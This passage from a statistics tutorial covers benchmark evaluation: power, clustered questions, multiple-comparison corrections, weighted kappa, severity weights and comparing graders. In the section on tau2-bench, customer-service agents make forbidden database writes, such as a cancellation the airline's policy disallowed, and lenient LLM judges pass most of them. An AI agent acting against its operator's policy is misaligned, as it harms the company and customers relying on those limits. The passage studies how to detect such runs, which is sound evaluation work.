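The gap is also unresolved, since detecting a true gap of 0.46 points with 80% power would take 20,255 questions. At the same flip rate, about 4,200 questions would be enough to detect a gap of 1 point. HellaSwag has more than twice that number, so it is large enough for someone who considers half a point unimportant.

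### Does power at the observed gap add anything?

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, object to calculating a test's power from the observed effect. This "observed power" depends only on the p-value. It is about 50% when p is 0.05, as in the HellaSwag comparison, and falls as p rises. Low observed power therefore cannot explain why a result was not significant, because it only restates the p-value.

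Kotawala accepts that, for a single pair, the ratio of available to required items contains no more information than the p-value, but replies that the paper uses the ratio to describe how large a benchmark would have to be to detect a gap of the displayed size, not to decide whether a ranking is true.

It is reasonable to ask how many questions a benchmark would need to detect a gap, but the answer can be very unstable when it is calculated from the observed gap. On Winogrande, another of the benchmarks, two models were one question apart out of 1,267, and the required number of questions was 2.4 million. A lead of 11 questions would also have been well within sampling error, but the required number would have been about 20,000.

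Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) points out that Hoenig and Heisey's objection is to judging a single test by its own observed effect. Kotawala also counts unresolved gaps across whole leaderboards, but this is still roughly a count of p-values above 0.005. It is better to choose the smallest gap that matters before looking at the scores, and to calculate how many items are needed to detect it. Once the scores are in, Hoenig and Heisey recommend confidence intervals, and equivalence tests to show that a difference is negligible.

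### When questions come in groups

Questions about the same passage or subject are often not independent, because a model that is better at one is likely to be better at the others. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the required number of items:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of items per group, and the ICC is the share of the variance in score differences that lies between groups. Suppose 1,000 questions come from 100 passages with ten questions each, and the ICC is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 526 independent ones.

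Even a small ICC matters when groups are large. MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject. For ranks 4 and 5, the ICC of 0.036 produces a design effect of 31.5, which reduces 12,032 questions to the equivalent of about 380. Resolving the 6.6-point gap between them requires 433, so it becomes unresolved. The gap between ranks 5 and 6 does too, which raises the number of unresolved gaps to six of nine.

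This correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, and 14 is a small sample. Someone who only wants to compare the models on these 14 subjects does not need it. The number of unresolved gaps also depends on the choice of groups. Five of the nine gaps were unresolved when Kotawala split each subject in half, and all nine were unresolved with four groups based on difficulty.

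The case for grouping questions is clearer in reading comprehension, where benchmark authors choose passages and then write several questions about each. Miller found that grouping by passage multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP but by only 1.10 on RACE-H.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 2.25 false alarms on average. There are three common corrections for m tests:

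- Bonferroni's method compares every p-value with 0.05 ÷ m. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less.
- Holm's method gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ m, the next with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that fails.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it declares significant. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k ÷ m, and accepts the k smallest.

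The gap between ranks 8 and 9 on MMLU-Pro shows the difference. Its exact p-value, 0.0078, is the sixth smallest of nine.

| Method | Threshold for the sixth p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.05 ÷ 9 = 0.0056 | No |
| Holm | 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.05 × 6 ÷ 9 = 0.033 | Yes |

Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg can also lead to different conclusions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning with 13 main tests, a p-value of 0.020 became 0.068 after Holm's correction and 0.024 after Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method is safer when a single false claim would be a serious problem, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening of many models, where a few false positives are acceptable.

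The correction should cover every comparison the evaluator makes or readers will draw from the ranking. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine models' published scores on MMLU, an older benchmark with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, though each had an uncorrected p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might well have found these gaps significant.

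Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the required number of items. With Bonferroni's method, 40 comparisons need about 2.11 times as many items each, which increases the number of unresolved gaps on the older leaderboard from 11 to 14. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala writes that the four unresolved pairs remain unresolved after correcting for all 45 pairs. The correction would also add a fifth, because ranks 5 and 6 would need 5,787 × 2.14, or about 12,400 questions, slightly more than the benchmark has.

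Newer models' scores can still differ enough for a small benchmark to rank them. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on graded scores from at most 160 tasks per pair, and 34 of the 36 gaps remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The other two gaps, of 1.2 and 1.9 points, were between neighbours on the leaderboard.

A leaderboard can also show the uncertainty in its rankings. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) resamples the benchmark's items and reports the range of ranks each system could occupy. It presents the top systems as a group instead of naming a single winner.

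## Pass marks and severity weights on the same answers

The leaderboards in the previous section count every wrong answer equally, so a misspelt name lowers a model's score as much as an invented court ruling. Severity weights make worse errors count more. Applying them to the same answers and verdicts can change how well graders appear to agree and which of two systems looks better.

### Weighted kappa

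Suppose two graders rate the worst problem in each of 100 answers as none, minor or severe:

| | B: none | B: minor | B: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: none | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| A: minor | 5 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| A: severe | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 55 | 30 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 75 answers, and Cohen's kappa is 0.56. All 25 disagreements are a single step apart, since neither grader calls an answer severe when the other finds no problem. Plain kappa gives no credit for this, but weighted kappa does:

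weighted kappa = 1 − observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance

Each pair of ratings has a weight from 0 (same rating) to 1 (opposite ends of the scale). The linear weight is the distance between the two ratings divided by the largest possible distance, and the quadratic weight is the square of the linear weight. A one-step disagreement on this scale therefore has a linear weight of 0.5 and a quadratic weight of 0.25.

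We calculate the chance term by multiplying the graders' rates, as for plain kappa. By chance, graders with these rates would be one step apart on 40% of answers and two steps apart on 17.25%. With linear weights, the chance disagreement is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.1725 × 1 = 0.3725.

| Weights | Observed disagreement | Chance disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.25 | 0.5725 | 0.56 |
| Linear | 0.125 | 0.3725 | 0.66 |
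| Quadratic | 0.0625 | 0.2725 | 0.77 |

Weighting raises kappa here because the graders' disagreements are smaller on average than chance would produce. If all 25 had been between "none" and "severe", weighting would have lowered kappa.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia et al., 2026) shows the effect of weighting on real scores. Three people rated a chatbot's answers about university exam rules from 0 to 2. For correctness, Fleiss' kappa was 0.519, but the average linear-weighted kappa between pairs of raters was about 0.60, because the raters often split between 1 and 2. For whether the university's documents supported the answer, the raters were unanimous on 90% of items, and weighting made little difference to kappa (0.85 against 0.87).

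Farinas and colleagues write that they averaged over pairs of raters because weighted kappa does not extend to more than two raters. That is true of Cohen's original formula, but *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a platform for grading by several people, gives a quadratic-weighted version of Fleiss' kappa. This version averages the weighted disagreement over all pairs of raters on each item, and the number of raters can vary between items.

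### Quadratic weights and the intraclass correlation

In 1973 Fleiss and Cohen showed that kappa with quadratic weights is almost the same as the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement. Both use squared distances. If we code none, minor and severe as 0, 1 and 2, the weighted kappa formula simplifies to:

quadratic weighted kappa = 2 × covariance ÷ [variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)²]

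The covariance measures how much the two graders' scores rise and fall together. In the example, the concordance correlation coefficient is 2 × 0.42 ÷ (0.5475 + 0.54 + 0.0025) = 0.771, and the ICC(2,1) of the same scores is 0.772. The small difference comes from dividing by n − 1 instead of n and disappears as the number of items grows, so there is no reason to report both.

On a binary scale, any two different grades are the same distance apart, so weights do not change kappa, and plain kappa is itself close to an intraclass correlation. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) derives this result for large samples.

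Like the ICC, quadratic weighted kappa therefore falls when one grader is harsher than the other and when the items are all alike. It also assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, so confusing "none" with "minor" counts as much as confusing "minor" with "severe". An evaluator who considers a severe problem five times as bad as a minor one could instead score the three ratings 0, 1 and 5 and weight each disagreement by the distance between the scores. Kappa is then 0.64.

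### Where to cut the scale

Many decisions need only two classes. An evaluator might reject every answer with a problem, or only those with a severe one. The same table gives a different kappa for each rule:

| What counts as a failure | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any problem | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Severe problems only | 0.90 | 0.745 | 0.61 |

Agreement is higher on severe problems, but kappa is lower because severe problems are rarer.

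The linear weighted kappa is an average of these two values, with more weight on the cut with less chance agreement: (0.34 + 0.155) ÷ (0.49 + 0.255) = 0.66. This works because a one-step disagreement puts the graders on opposite sides of one cut, and a two-step disagreement puts them on opposite sides of both. Linear weights therefore suit someone who has not settled on a pass mark. The quadratic value of 0.77 is higher than the kappa at either cut, so it would overstate how consistently these graders would pass and fail answers.

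Human labels can need a cut-off too. For *L2-Bench*, a benchmark on language teaching, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) compared an automated grader with the majority verdict of several teachers and other practitioners. Kappa was 0.746 when at least 67% of the practitioners had to agree. They also calculated agreement at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 100%, so that the result would not depend on one arbitrary choice.

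### Two judges on a nine-level scale

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) measured how serious language models' factual errors are. Automated judges scored answers from 21 open-weight models on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (mostly invented), in half-point steps. A score of 2 means a substantively wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on. Each answer was scored by two judges, drawn in rotation from a pool of models that excluded the one being tested.

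Both judges returned a score for 60,568 answers. Weighted kappa on these was 0.285 with linear weights and 0.374 with quadratic weights. The ICC(2,1) was also 0.374, as Fleiss and Cohen's result predicts.

One of Wang's two reasons for the low values is that nine levels produce little chance agreement, which Wang says lowers kappa. But for a given observed agreement, less chance agreement raises kappa. A fine scale does make exact matches rarer, but weighted kappa hardly penalises near misses. A half-point disagreement receives only 1/8 of the full penalty with linear weights and 1/64 with quadratic ones. Three human raters also reached quadratic kappas of 0.65 to 0.66 on the same nine levels. Their kappas may be higher partly because Wang selected their 519 answers to cover the whole range of severity, and more varied items raise kappa.

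Wang's other reason, that judges disagree systematically about wordy and hedged answers, is more plausible. An expert checked 340 answers that a judge had scored 2 and found that a third of them (114) deserved only 0 or 0.5. Some were correct but heavily caveated, and others were correct but rounded differently from the reference. The judges also differed in leniency.

Averaging two judges' scores raises the reliability to 0.545. Reaching 0.80 would take seven judges, by the formula for averaged scores given earlier. If the two judges were more than a point apart, a third judge scored the answer and Wang published the median instead of the average.

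Averaging the judges' scores also doesn't correct any shared tendency to overrate severity. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges flagged (scored 2.5 or higher) every answer that a person had scored that high, but only 18% of their flags were correct. The published rates imply two correct flags and nine false ones, so the perfect detection rate is based on only two answers.

The second judge often failed to score answers from small models. For Phi-3.5-mini, only 95 of 4,000 answers had two scores, so the overall kappa is weak evidence of agreement on that model.

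The study's results support its main argument that models with similar error rates can differ greatly in the severity of their errors. Mistral Medium 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 were both wrong on about 59% of questions, but 16.1% of Mistral's answers had an error of severity 2 or higher, compared with 6.9% of DeepSeek's. Some of this gap may be due to the judges' overrating, which varied between models.

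Wang prefers to summarise severity with an index from earthquake research that measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. A low value is meant to indicate a model whose rare errors are catastrophic. The paper's leading example is DeepSeek V3.2 and Ministral 14B, which have the same error rate but index values of 0.66 and 1.12. Both models made errors of severity 3 or higher on 0.43% of questions. At 2.5 or higher, DeepSeek made fewer (1.1% against 1.8%), although its index suggests the opposite. The share of questions with errors above a severity cut-off is a better measure of how often a model makes serious errors, because the index describes the shape of the distribution.

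The index is also sensitive to the number of levels. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the resulting ranking of models correlated with the original at only 0.43, and with five levels the correlation was 0.16. Wang concludes that users must keep all nine levels, but people in the pilot could reliably distinguish only six, which is a reason to distrust a ranking that depends on nine.

### Twelve minor failures against eight severe ones

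Severity can also reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 questions. A alone fails 12 of them, each with severity 1, and B alone fails 8, each with severity 5. They do equally well on the other 80.

| Test | Question it answers | Which system is worse | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar, all failures | Does one system fail more often? | A, by 12 to 8 | 0.50 |
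| McNemar, severe failures | Does one system fail severely more often? | B, by 8 to 0 | 0.008 |
| Paired t-test | Is the average severity different? | B, by 0.28 points | 0.054 |
| Permutation test | The same | B, by 0.28 points | 0.062 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Do the differences lean one way, ranked by size? | B | 0.30 |

The McNemar results are exact p-values. None of the five is wrong, but they address different questions, so an evaluator has to decide which question matters before choosing a test.

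**The paired t-test** starts from the difference on each question, here B's severity minus A's. Eight differences are +5, twelve are −1 and eighty are 0, so the mean is (40 − 12) ÷ 100 = 0.28. The standard deviation of the differences is 1.44, and dividing it by √100 gives a standard error of 0.144. The test statistic is:

t = mean difference ÷ standard error = 0.28 ÷ 0.144 = 1.95

Comparing this to a t distribution with 99 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.054. The 95% interval for the mean runs from just below 0 to 0.56.

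The t-test assumes that the mean would be roughly normally distributed over repeated samples. That is doubtful here, because the eight severe failures account for 94% of the sum of squared differences.

**The paired permutation test**, which *ExpertCrowd-SWE* used for coding agents, avoids this assumption by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. If the systems were interchangeable, each difference would be as likely to go one way as the other. Only 20 differences are nonzero, so we can calculate the mean for every combination of signs. In 6.2% of these combinations, the mean is at least 0.28 in either direction.

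The paired bootstrap resamples questions, keeping both systems' scores on each question together. Its 95% interval for the mean difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.58, which excludes zero, although the t-test and the permutation test give p-values slightly above 0.05. All three methods provide almost the same evidence. Bootstrap intervals tend to be slightly too narrow when a few questions dominate the result, so this interval does not establish that the systems differ.

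When questions are related, the paired bootstrap should resample whole groups. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did this in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which compared AI systems' medical advice on 100 cases and 1,000 variants of them.

**The Wilcoxon signed-rank test** replaces the sizes of the differences with ranks:

1. Drop the questions with no difference, which leaves 20.
2. Rank the rest by size, ignoring the sign. The twelve differences of 1 share ranks 1 to 12, so each gets 6.5. The eight differences of 5 share ranks 13 to 20 and get 16.5 each.
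3. Add up the ranks on each side. The total is 12 × 6.5 = 78 for A's failures and 8 × 16.5 = 132 for B's.

If neither side had an advantage, each total would be 105 on average, with a standard deviation of about 26. A total of 132 is only one standard deviation above that, so p is 0.30.

The Wilcoxon test, which evaluators often choose because their scores are not normally distributed, replaces the severity weights with ranks. In this example a severe failure counts 16.5 ÷ 6.5, or about 2.5, times as much as a minor one, and it would count the same if its severity were 2 or 2,000. The test suits scores whose order is meaningful but the sizes of the gaps between them are not, so it is a poor choice for an evaluator who has decided that one severe failure is as bad as five minor ones.

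The result also depends on how the test treats ties. Some software offers a variant by John Pratt, which ranks the zero differences along with the others before dropping them. The minor failures then get rank 86.5 and the severe ones 96.5, so they count almost equally. The totals become 1,038 for A's failures and 772 for B's, and A now looks worse (p = 0.51). Rubric scores often produce many ties, so a paper should state which variant it used.

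### Effect sizes for graded scores

The mean difference is the easiest effect size to interpret. In the example, B adds 0.28 severity points per question. The mean difference should be reported with a confidence interval and the number of failures at each severity level, because eight severe failures or many minor ones could produce the same mean.

The standardised difference is the mean difference divided by a standard deviation. Using the standard deviation of the paired differences gives 0.28 ÷ 1.44 = 0.19. Some papers divide by the typical standard deviation of each system's own scores, which gives 0.28 if neither system failed on the other 80 questions. The two versions can differ much more than this, so a report needs to state which denominator it uses. Standardising makes it easier to compare results from scales with different units, but the result no longer shows how much harm the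 difference represents.

The rank-biserial correlation belongs with the Wilcoxon test. It is the difference between the two rank totals divided by their sum:

rank-biserial correlation = (132 − 78) ÷ 210 = 0.26

It is 1 if every difference goes against B and −1 if every difference goes against A. Like the odds ratio for McNemar's test, it ignores questions on which the systems tie. If we added 100 questions that both systems answered perfectly, it would stay at 0.26, but the mean difference would halve to 0.14 points.

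### Why the weights come first

An evaluator who has seen the results can often choose weights that give the answer they prefer. The table below compares A and B using different numbers of points for a severe failure, with everything else kept the same.

| Points for a severe failure | System with the higher average severity | t-test p | Wilcoxon p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, by 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
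| 2 | B, by 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 5 | B, by 0.28 | 0.054 | 0.30 |
| 10 | B, by 0.68 | 0.016 | 0.30 |

Evaluators can also change kappa by choosing different weights or a different cut-off. The same table of 100 answers gave values from 0.56 to 0.77. A p-value or a confidence interval does not account for this kind of selection, so evaluators should fix the weights, the cut-off and the test before they see any scores.

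Weights are easier to defend when they follow written definitions. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of whether AI-written code is secure. The benchmark gives critical vulnerabilities a weight of 4, high-severity ones 2 and medium ones 1. A vulnerability is critical if it can directly let an attacker run code remotely or take over the whole system. The protocol reports both weighted and unweighted scores. The 34 critical cases are 35% of the benchmark but 55% of the total weight, so a model that failed all of them and passed everything else would score 65% unweighted and 45% weighted.

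Wu and colleagues also weight medical errors by severity, but one of their main measures, the share of cases with a potentially severe error, needs no weights. That share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% for individual models.

It also helps to report the weight at which the conclusion changes. B has the higher total severity whenever a severe failure counts for more than 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 minor ones. Most readers can judge whether their own weight is above 1.5, even if they would not have chosen 5. Evaluators can also check whether a conclusion holds without weights. *IatroBench* (2026), a pre-registered benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, weights scenarios by clinical urgency from 1 to 4 and reports that three of its hypotheses hold with and without the weights.

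### A benchmark with both scores

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) compared weighted and unweighted scores for 20 models. Each model read the documents for ten fictional military crises and wrote a planning brief for each crisis. GPT-5.6 then checked the briefs against 1,257 pass/fail requirements. A brief loses 9, 5 or 2 points for missing a requirement, depending on the requirement's importance. It also loses 5 or 9 points for specific mistakes listed in the rubric, such as treating an uncertain attribution as confirmed fact. The researchers froze these weights before each run. They divided each brief's points by the maximum, so a perfect brief scores 1.

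| Model | Rubric items correct | Weighted score | Mistakes per brief | Critical mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.8% | 0.574 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 58.3% | 0.540 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.4% | 0.485 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.3% | 0.481 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48.9% | 0.434 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 49.2% | 0.430 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

The two scores give nearly the same ranking. The top eight models have the same order on both, and the rank correlation across all 20 is 0.99. Weights can change a ranking only if some models are relatively better at the important items and others at the unimportant ones. Here 81% of the items have one of the two highest positive weights, and models that did well on some items mostly did well on the rest.

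Severity still matters even though the two scores agree. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are almost tied on both, but Kimi made nearly twice as many critical mistakes. The average scenario has about 720 positive points, so Kimi's extra mistakes lowered its score by only about 0.02, and it made up most of that by meeting more of the requirements. A commander who fears critical mistakes would learn more from the last column than from either score, which is why Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report these counts. Edgell and colleagues also acknowledge that their weighted score under-represents violations such as cultural insensitivity, because these are rare and most of the points come from positive criteria.

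The heaviest penalties also rest on the least reliable verdicts. Four military planners graded a sample of the same items, and the automated grader's agreement with their majority varied by severity:

| Type of item | Points | Items | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly important | 2 | 24 | 0.83 |
| Important | 5 | 47 | 0.65 |
| Critically important | 9 | 51 | 0.49 |
| Detrimental | −5 | 20 | 0.37 |
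| Critically detrimental | −9 | 22 | 0.21 |

On the 22 critically detrimental items, the experts found the mistake about twice and the grader found it about ten times. The samples are small. These items are also scored in reverse, so "pass" means the mistake is present, and this confused both people and the model. The researchers corrected the wording of 13 such items before running the benchmark. Still, a severity weight multiplies the grader's errors as well as the system's failures, so measuring agreement separately at each severity level is worthwhile.

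The published intervals for the weighted score extend about 0.08 on either side, which is too wide to separate neighbouring models. But each interval is for a single model, so a paired bootstrap over the ten shared crises might separate more of them.

In other benchmarks, the choice of score does change the winner. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested factual knowledge and subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but not when a model admitted it didn't know. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36%, scored highest after the penalty because it gave fewer wrong answers. Based on the published rates, Claude would overtake Grok with any penalty above about 0.4 points per wrong answer. In *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests emotional support, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 0.841 to 0.839 before deductions for harmful behaviour and trailed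 by 0.733 to 0.761 after them.

Individual models can also change rank substantially even when the rank correlation is high. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, compared its weighted score with a strict pass mark that requires success in all three attempts at a task. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.94, but one of the 60 results moved 17 places.

A pass mark can take severity into account. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion marked as crucial or critical. The benchmark also calculates a severity-weighted score with partial credit, but its leaderboard uses the pass rate. Under the pass rule, an agent cannot make up for a critical failure by doing well on other criteria, whereas Kimi K3 could in the planning benchmark.

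## Four evaluators of the same agent runs

The scores and rankings in the previous sections all depend on a grader's verdicts, and Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared the graders themselves. Im ran customer-service agents 2,160 times on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database. Four evaluators scored every run:

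- The benchmark's own check compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones.
- The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript without knowing the correct outcome. It grades each run twice, and a split counts as a pass.
- A second version of the judge also reads the company's policy.
- The write rule uses no language model. It fails a run if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or left it alone when the task called for one.

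Companies that deploy agents seldom have correct outcomes to compare with, so many rely on a judge. In one run, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow the agent to do so. The benchmark's check and the write rule failed the run. The conversation went smoothly, and the judge passed the run.

### Agreement close to chance

The judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's check on only 56.2%, so it was repeatable without measuring the same thing. The published counts give this table:

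| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check: pass | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Check: fail | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

Chance agreement is 53.1%, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.07. The check failed 82% of the runs that the judge failed, so a fail from the judge is worth investigating. But the check passed 55% of the runs that the judge passed, compared with 53% of all runs, so a pass from the judge adds little information.

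McNemar's test can compare two graders as well as two systems. The discordant pairs are the 929 runs that only the judge passed and the 17 that only the check passed, so the statistic is (929 − 17)² ÷ 946 = 879. The runs are not independent, because each of the 90 tasks contributed 24 of them. But even if all 24 runs of a task always had the same result, correcting for this would mean dividing the statistic by 24, which leaves 37 and a p-value of about one in a billion. The judge is far more lenient, passing 95.6% of runs compared with the check's 53.4%.

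### Agreement and equal pass rates are different things

Kappa measures whether two graders give the same verdicts on the same items, and McNemar's test checks whether they give yes verdicts equally often. Two graders can do well on either measure and badly on the other, as the invented counts in the first two rows of this table show.

| Graders | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Kappa | McNemar p |
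|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated verdicts | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Close agreement | 480 | 35 | 5 | 480 | 0.92 | 0.000001 |
| Im's judge and the check | 1,136 | 929 | 17 | 78 | 0.07 | near 0 |
| *CheckerBench* judge and people | 59 | 7 | 4 | 30 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the graders agree no more often than they would by chance. Their disagreements are split evenly between the two directions, so McNemar's test shows no significant difference. A non-significant result is therefore not evidence of agreement. In the second row, the graders agree on 96% of items, but 35 of their 40 disagreements are in the same direction. This creates a 3-point gap in pass rates, which may be too small to matter despite the tiny p-value.

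The last row comes from *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that look for bugs in code. Three people checked its judge on six sets of 100 items. Kappa was between 0.76 and 0.86, and the published counts give McNemar p-values of at least 0.45 for all six sets. This is good evidence that the judge agrees with people, but weaker evidence that it is equally lenient. For the set in the table, the 95% interval for the difference in yes rates runs from −3.5 to +9.5 points, so the judge could still be noticeably more lenient than people.

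McNemar's test can also compare how accurate two graders are. The analyst first marks each verdict right or wrong against a trusted label, then counts the discordant pairs. If one grader wrongly passes ten answers and another wrongly fails ten, they can have the same accuracy but very different pass rates, so a paper that reports a McNemar p-value for graders should state whether it tested accuracy or pass rates. Soumik compared the accuracy of different grading prompts on the same 400 items, so a significant result means that a prompt brought the grader closer to the human labels.

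### Eleven forbidden writes

Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict, because disagreement between the judge and the check does not show which is right. They recorded whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They settled their disagreements afterwards.

| Question | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
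|---|---|---|---|
| Task handled correctly | 84% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Policy followed, first attempt | 65% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Policy followed, after clarifying the criterion | 74% | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Right decision about changing the database | 75% | 0.48 | 0.53 |

On policy compliance, clarifying the criterion raised observed agreement by 9 points, but kappa did not rise, partly because both people now called most runs compliant. Im treats this as the prevalence paradox, but the two people also differed in leniency. The coefficients imply that one called 83 runs compliant and the other 100, with 24 disagreements in one direction and 7 in the other (McNemar p = 0.003). This difference accounts for more than half of the remaining disagreements.

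The next table compares the evaluators with the final labels. The original judge had seen shortened versions of long transcripts, so the judges in this table read the whole transcript. Agreement is estimated for all 2,160 runs because Im deliberately sampled some kinds of run more heavily than others.

| Evaluator | Agreement on the task | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong database decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
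|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's check | 82% | 0 | 40 | 9 |
| Write rule | 77% | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62% | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0 | 51 | 40 |

A grader that passed every run would have reached 57% agreement on the task, so GPT-4.1 mini added very little. With the shortened transcripts, it passed all 11 forbidden writes. GPT-4.1, the larger model of the same generation, passed 9 of them without the policy and 10 with it.

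The write rule's perfect score on the 11 forbidden writes follows from how Im defined them. A run counted if people called the decision wrong and the agent had changed the database in a task that called for no change, and the rule fails every run with such a change. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test. The rule caught fewer than half of them, mostly because it cannot detect when a needed change had the wrong content or timing. Someone must also specify in advance whether each task calls for a change.

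Eleven runs are also too few to estimate a detection rate. GPT-5.6 Sol caught five of them without the policy. Even if the runs are independent, that result is compatible with a true rate from 17% to 77%. Sol's lead over GPT-4.1 mini on these 11 runs is not significant by McNemar's test, regardless of how much their catches overlap. The evidence that Sol is the stricter judge comes from the full set of 53 wrong decisions, of which Sol caught 34 and GPT-4.1 mini caught 6.

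Im found no judge significantly better than the write rule, but this does not show that the rule is as good as the best judge. Sol's agreement on the task was 2.9 points lower than the rule's, with a 95% interval from 14.0 points lower to 8.2 points higher. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calls such a result "inconclusive" and counts two judges as equal only if the 90% interval for their difference lies within 5 points of zero.

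Which evaluator is best depends on how bad each kind of error is. With the policy, Sol caught six more forbidden writes but failed 29 more fully correct runs. If only these errors matter, adding the policy is worthwhile in this sample when missing a forbidden write is at least five times as bad as failing a fully correct run. The ratio would have to be higher in a service where forbidden writes are rarer.

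### Cochran's Q for three or more graders

With three or more graders, Cochran's Q tests whether they all have the same pass rate. William Cochran, a statistician, published it in 1950 as an extension of McNemar's test. For k graders:

Q = k(k − 1) × sum of (each grader's passes − average passes)² ÷ sum of [L × (k − L)]

Here L is the number of graders that pass an item. Unanimous items add nothing to the denominator because either L or k − L is zero. With two graders, Q equals McNemar's uncorrected statistic.

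Suppose three graders score 100 answers. All three pass 60 and fail 20. Of the other 20, A and B pass ten, A alone passes eight, and C alone passes two. The totals are 78 passes for A, 70 for B and 62 for C, with an average of 70. Each split answer adds 2 to the bottom, so:

Q = 3 × 2 × (8² + 0² + 8²) ÷ 40 = 19.2

If the pass rates were equal, Q would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, here 2. That gives p = 0.00007, but does not show which graders differ. The usual follow-up is a McNemar test for each pair, with a correction for multiple tests:

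| Pair | Discordant counts | Exact p | After Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 18 and 2 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| A and B | 8 and 0 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| B and C | 10 and 2 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

In Im's study, the published percentages imply pass rates of 53% for the check, 77% for the write rule and 96% for the judge, and a Q of about 1,300. Dividing Q by 24 to allow for repeated runs still leaves 54, so the pass rates clearly differ. Like McNemar's test, Q does not measure agreement. Three graders that each pass a random half of the items will usually have a small Q, even though they agree only by chance.

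### The Stuart–Maxwell test for more than two verdicts

Graders often choose among three or more verdicts, such as "safe", "dual-use" and "unsafe". The Stuart–Maxwell test checks whether two graders differ in how often they use each verdict. In *Comparing the Classification of Subjects by Two Independent Judges* (1970), A. E. Maxwell had in mind cases such as the diagnosis of psychiatric patients.

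For three verdicts, let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the differences between the graders' totals for each verdict. Let s₁₂ be the number of items on which one grader chose verdict 1 and the other verdict 2, in either order, and define s₁₃ and s₂₃ the same way. Then:

χ² = (s₂₃d₁² + s₁₃d₂² + s₁₂d₃²) ÷ (s₁₂s₁₃ + s₁₂s₂₃ + s₁₃s₂₃)

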